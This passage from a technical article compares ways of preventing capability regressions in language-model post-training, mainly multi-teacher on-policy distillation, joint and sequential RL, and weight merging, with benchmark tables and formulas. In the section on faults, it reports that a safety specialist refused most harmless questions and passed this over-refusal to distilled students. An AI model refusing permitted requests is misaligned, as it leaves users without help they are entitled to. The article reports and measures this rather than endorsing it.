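Scores fell over the two stages by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Most of the AIME drop happened during SFT, so that part can't be attributed to preference training. The half-point drop during general RL could easily be chance, even though Qwen averaged 64 answers to each question. The LiveCodeBench score fell slightly more during general RL than during SFT.

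Qwen had tried to prevent the loss during SFT by using the model's own answers to earlier training prompts as reasoning examples, after filtering out the bad ones. This is a form of replay with a fixed set of answers. Chen and colleagues found that training on such a set can still cause forgetting, even when the answers are correct and come from the model itself.

The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. The team accepted this trade-off to make the model more versatile. That is a reasonable choice for a general assistant, given gains of 12 points on IFEval and 22 on ToolUse.

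The explanation that breadth causes the loss is less convincing, because a joint stage should then cause it too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists instruction following, format, preferences, tool use and specialised tasks as the targets of general RL, but not mathematics, so the model may simply have had too little practice at it. Adding mathematics prompts to general RL would have helped to separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-R1's final stage did include mathematics, and its AIME score rose, which slightly favours lack of practice.

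In non-thinking mode, the model's AIME score rose from 28.5 to 31.0 during general RL, so the loss also didn't extend to answers without reasoning.

Wang and colleagues note that Qwen later went back to releasing separate thinking and non-thinking models, and that the dedicated thinking models did much better at reasoning than the combined ones.

### Arguments on each side, with replies

Losses that build up along a sequence are an argument for joint training, but avoiding them doesn't guarantee a better model. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, chat and mathematics in turn, the first stage raised the average instruction-following score by 9.9 points, to 38.6. Chat training then lowered it to 36.9 and mathematics to 36.7, losing about a fifth of the gain. Yet the joint run in the same study scored half a point lower overall than the sequential runs.

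Supporters of separate stages argue that a model learns each domain better when it trains on that domain alone. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason for training a small model on one domain at a time. But *MintAct* (2026) reports that a model trained jointly to operate phones and desktop computers did better on average than specialists trained on either one. Those two tasks are closely related, though, and performance didn't improve on visual tool use, a less related task that the joint stage left out.

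Separate stages also make it easier to find the cause of a drop in performance, since developers can test the model before and after each one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists this as an advantage of its schedule. In a joint run, developers can track every benchmark during training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano, but they can't tell from a falling score which domain is responsible. To find out, they would have to remove domains one at a time and retrain.

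Adding a skill late also takes less compute with separate stages, because the developer can append a stage without repeating the others. But the appended stage trains the model on the new skill alone, which can make it forget old ones, so the developer may need to mix in old prompts anyway.

Few developers use one approach for everything. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* allows domains that don't conflict to share a stage, and NVIDIA's joint recipe for Nemotron 3 Super still ended with separate stages for software engineering and RLHF. The joint stage included preference rewards, so the model had already trained on them before the separate RLHF stage. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* described running RLVR and RLHF together, with each answer sent to the appropriate checker or reward model.

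Lambert says industry developers mix sequential training, parallel branches and merging, and haven't accepted NVIDIA's one-domain-at-a-time schedule as the state of the art. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek has since replaced its joint training stage with distillation from several specialist models, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

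## Repairing regressions by distilling from specialist models

In 2026, several developers stopped relying on the order or mixture of training domains to prevent regressions. Instead, they keep a strong model for each domain and use these models as teachers for a single student. Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers.

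The teachers can be checkpoints from earlier in the same schedule. If a model was good at mathematics before RLHF, a copy saved at that point can teach the later model what it lost. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage in which the last checkpoint of each earlier stage becomes a teacher. Other developers train specialists in parallel from one SFT model, so training in one domain cannot undo training in another before distillation begins.

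### One step of distillation

NVIDIA put distillation in the middle of the Nemotron-Cascade 2 schedule, partly because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. The three teacher models all came from the same SFT checkpoint.

| What it teaches | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | The SFT checkpoint itself |
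| Human preferences | The SFT checkpoint after a separate run of RLHF |
| Instruction following, science, tool use and structured output | A checkpoint from after the instruction-following and joint stages |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a training step that works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The training code picks the teacher for that prompt's domain.
3. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer. It writes nothing itself.
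4. The update makes each token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

The advantage of token $t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The update then increases

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t w_t\,a_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

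while treating $w_t$ and $a_t$ as constants. The weight $w_t$ corrects for a technical mismatch. One program generates the answers and another trains the model, and they compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. $w_t$ is the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. If this ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, the token has no effect on the update.

In the earlier example, chat training raised a model's chance of skipping its working on an arithmetic problem from 5% to 28%. Suppose the teacher is the model from before chat training, and the first token of the answer determines whether the student skips. If the student skips, that token's advantage is log(0.05/0.28), or −1.72. If the generating program gave the token a probability of 0.25, its weight is 0.28/0.25 = 1.12, and the weighted advantage is −1.93. If the student starts on the working instead,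 the advantage is log(0.95/0.72), or 0.28. Both updates make skipping less common, and both advantages reach zero when the student's chance of skipping is back to 5%.

This advantage is the same as the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward, with β set to 1 and the teacher as the reference policy. Distilling mathematics from an earlier checkpoint therefore applies a KL penalty on mathematics prompts, which an RLHF stage with only chat prompts cannot do.

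### Why a score for every token is faster

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 1,000-token solution goes wrong at token 300, the update also lowers the probability of the 299 good tokens before it, and these errors average out only over many answers. In distillation, tokens on which the teacher and student agree have advantages near zero, so the update concentrates on the tokens where they differ.

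GRPO also needs a group of answers to each prompt, and the model learns nothing from them when they all earn the same reward. Distillation can train the model on a single answer without checking whether it is correct. NVIDIA first used four answers to each of 128 prompts, but later found that one answer to each of 512 prompts made training slightly more stable.

Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The one-point difference is less than a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence that distillation is better.

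The results on ArenaHard v2, a newer version of ArenaHard, are stronger.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched RLHF on creative writing in a third of the steps and scored almost five points higher on hard prompts. The difference in the number of generated answers may be even larger. Distillation generated about 27,000 answers in 52 steps, while the RLHF run generated about 328,000 in 160 steps if it used the same batch size as the model's main RLHF stage.

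However, these figures exclude the RLHF used to train the teacher. Distillation quickly transfers an ability that a model already has, but a developer without a suitable teacher has to train one first.

### Why teachers should share a starting point

NVIDIA's three teachers came from the same SFT checkpoint as the student, so they use the same tokenizer and the code can compare their probabilities directly with the student's. They also write similarly to the student, which matters because a teacher's probabilities are less informative on text it would never have produced.

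In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from an SFT version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then distilled them into that SFT model. The student's average score on AIME 2025 and 2026 rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. When they replaced the mathematics teacher with the stronger and much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was not trained from that SFT model, the score fell to 48.6%. The KL divergence per token between the student and the larger teacher started at about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the original teacher. With a version of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and accuracy fell below 1%.

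NVIDIA had a milder form of this problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, because it had trained many of the teachers on their own SFT data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding a brief round of SFT on the teacher's data before distillation to fix this. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, distillation raised the student's score from 31.0 to 33.0 without this warm-up and to 44.4 with it. NVIDIA doesn't report a score after the warm-up alone, so some of the extra gain may have come directly from the SFT.

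### MiMo-V2-Flash: specialists from one SFT model

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as a solution to the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety, then distilled them into one model. By default, it also adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal:

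$$a_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A$$

Here $A$ is an advantage, such as GRPO's, and α is its weight. This term still rewards correct answers after the student matches its teacher.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
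| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Scores rose on 10 of the 12 benchmarks in Xiaomi's full table. Creative writing fell by 3.9 points and GPQA by 0.6. On both, the best available teacher was the student's own starting checkpoint. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher, the only one in the table trained with SFT instead of reinforcement learning.

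The "before" scores come from the SFT model, so the table measures how well distillation combined the specialists, not how well it repaired damage from an earlier reinforcement learning stage.

### DeepSeek-V4: every possible token

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a distillation stage with more than ten teachers. DeepSeek trained them with an adapted version of its V3.2 recipe and made separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning.

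NVIDIA's method scores only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek instead calculates the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, because it found single-token estimates noisy and often unstable. In the arithmetic example, the single-token advantage is either −1.72 or 0.28, depending on what the student writes, and averages −0.28. The full calculation gives that average, which is the negative of the KL divergence, without needing many samples.

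Storing each teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary would take too much memory, because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last layer, which is much smaller, and recomputes the probabilities during training. It also sorts the data by teacher so that GPU memory only has to hold one teacher's output head, the component that converts the stored outputs into probabilities, at a time.

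Developers disagree about whether the full calculation is worthwhile. NVIDIA found that matching the teacher's whole distribution, or just its most likely tokens, consistently did worse on some agent tasks. Ma and colleagues found that using 64 tokens made little difference when the teachers shared the student's starting point.

DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the losses it associates with joint reinforcement learning and weight merging. Its description of the stage includes no before-and-after scores, so readers can't tell how much DeepSeek-V4 gained from the change or whether any ability got worse.

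### Nemotron 3 Ultra: what remained after two rounds

NVIDIA gives more detail about Nemotron 3 Ultra, which went through a joint RLVR stage before distillation. Each environment's share of a batch had become small, so NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists and distilled them in two rounds. Some of the second round's teachers were trained starting from the improved student.

The table shows scores for eight of the 11 benchmarks NVIDIA lists. GDPVal covers professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard questions from many academic subjects.

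| Benchmark | After joint RLVR | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IFBench | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
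| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Every score finished at or above its post-RLVR level, although the LiveCodeBench score fell by one point in the second round. The student scored higher than its teacher on Terminal Bench, perhaps because learning office tasks from another teacher had made it better at working with data.

The weakest results are on mathematics, code and HLE. The reasoning teacher was trained on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student was not trained on. NVIDIA suggests that the student rarely generates those lines of reasoning, so the teacher can rarely reward them. A warm-up barely helped on HLE. Distillation can restore a skill much more easily if an earlier stage has only made it less common than if the student no longer shows it at all.

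NVIDIA's table lists only the areas that it chose to report after distillation, so losses elsewhere could go unnoticed.

### Distillation against other schedules and weight merging

Ma and colleagues compare the methods most directly, using the same SFT model and domains for each. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the SFT model each method kept, averaged over the three domains.

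| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Share of gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
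| Sequential reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Plain weight averaging | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |

Distillation clearly beat the sequential schedule, which trained instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. Under that schedule, performance in mathematics declined during the software stage. Distillation's lead over joint training is less certain, because more than half of it comes from a 1.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified. That is eight of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the researchers ran the test only once.

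Plain averaging and task arithmetic both merge weights without further training. If $\theta_0$ is the SFT model and $\theta_k$ is the specialist for domain $k$, the merged weights are

$$\theta_0+\lambda\sum_k(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

Plain averaging of three specialists sets λ to 1/3, so the merged model gets only a third of each specialist's change, and it kept about a third of the gains. Task arithmetic, which lets the developer choose λ, did much better, so the results of merging depend strongly on the method.

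Two other studies make a stronger case for merging. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that merging recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains on Qwen3-8B and 87.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. Merging took minutes on a CPU, although choosing the best merge still required tests on GPUs.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) found that merging specialist models beat distilling from them. The study used public specialists in logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, all trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Distilling from them one after another gave an average score of 42.9 across 14 benchmarks. A final repair stage, which used a saved checkpoint from each earlier stage as a teacher, raised the average to 48.6. Distilling from all five specialists together gave 49.0.

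A merging method called TIES scored 52.3 with no training. It keeps only the largest changes from each specialist and resolves conflicts over their direction before combining them. But Qiu warns that the conditions were unusually favourable, since each specialist's changes were no more than 0.5% of the size of the original weights. Using TIES to merge the specialists one at a time gave the second-highest average, 50.4, but the merged model responded safely to only 20% of harmful requests in one test.

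Merging takes little compute, so it is worth trying before distillation when the specialists share a starting point. *InfiX-V1* (2026) combined the two methods by merging several SFT models to make the student, then distilling reinforcement learning specialists into it.

### Faults, gaps and costs

Distillation passes on a teacher's faults as well as its skills. In Qiu's study, the safety specialist answered only 25% of a set of harmless questions and refused most of the rest. The student answered 95% of the same questions before the repair stage, but models that went through a repair stage answered between 13% and 27%. Those models also became much better at refusing harmful requests.

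The teacher's signal also disappears once the student matches the teacher. To improve the student further, developers can add an ordinary reward, as Xiaomi did, or train new specialists from the improved student. When Ma and colleagues repeated the process for mathematics and instruction following, the student's share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%.

Developers have to sort prompts by domain, but many real requests belong to more than one. A request to explain a proof to a nervous student in under 100 words involves mathematics, chat and instruction following. Sending it to the mathematics teacher would not directly protect the other two skills. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, developers of every such system have to decide which teacher to use, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts between domains.

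Distillation doesn't protect an ability that has no teacher or prompts. NVIDIA partly addresses this by using the student's pre-distillation checkpoint as an extra teacher. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, this "self-anchor" has a 10% share, alongside four specialists. It can limit new losses but can't restore abilities the checkpoint had already lost. Even with the anchor, some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so developers still need to watch individual scores and decide when to stop.

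Training the specialists takes most of the computing. Ma and colleagues used about 500,000 generated answers to train their three specialists, roughly as many as for the joint run. Distillation then reached its best level in instruction following and software engineering with another 25,000 to 30,000 answers each. In *To Mix or To Merge*, distilled specialists also took more GPU time than joint training. In return for the extra computing, separate teams can work in parallel, and a failed run affects only one domain.

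Adding teachers increases storage more than computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from 12 specialists in which only one teacher scores each answer, so the computation needed for scoring depends on the number of answers, not the number of teachers.

Repair takes less training when the teachers are checkpoints the developer has already saved. In Qiu's small experiment, the training sequence took 3.4 hours and the repair stage added 1.1 hours. IBM could have tried the same approach with Granite 4.1, using the checkpoint from before RLHF to teach mathematics and the one from after it to teach chat. That might have restored the lost mathematics performance while protecting the chat gains, but exceeding the earlier mathematics score would probably have required more reinforcement learning.
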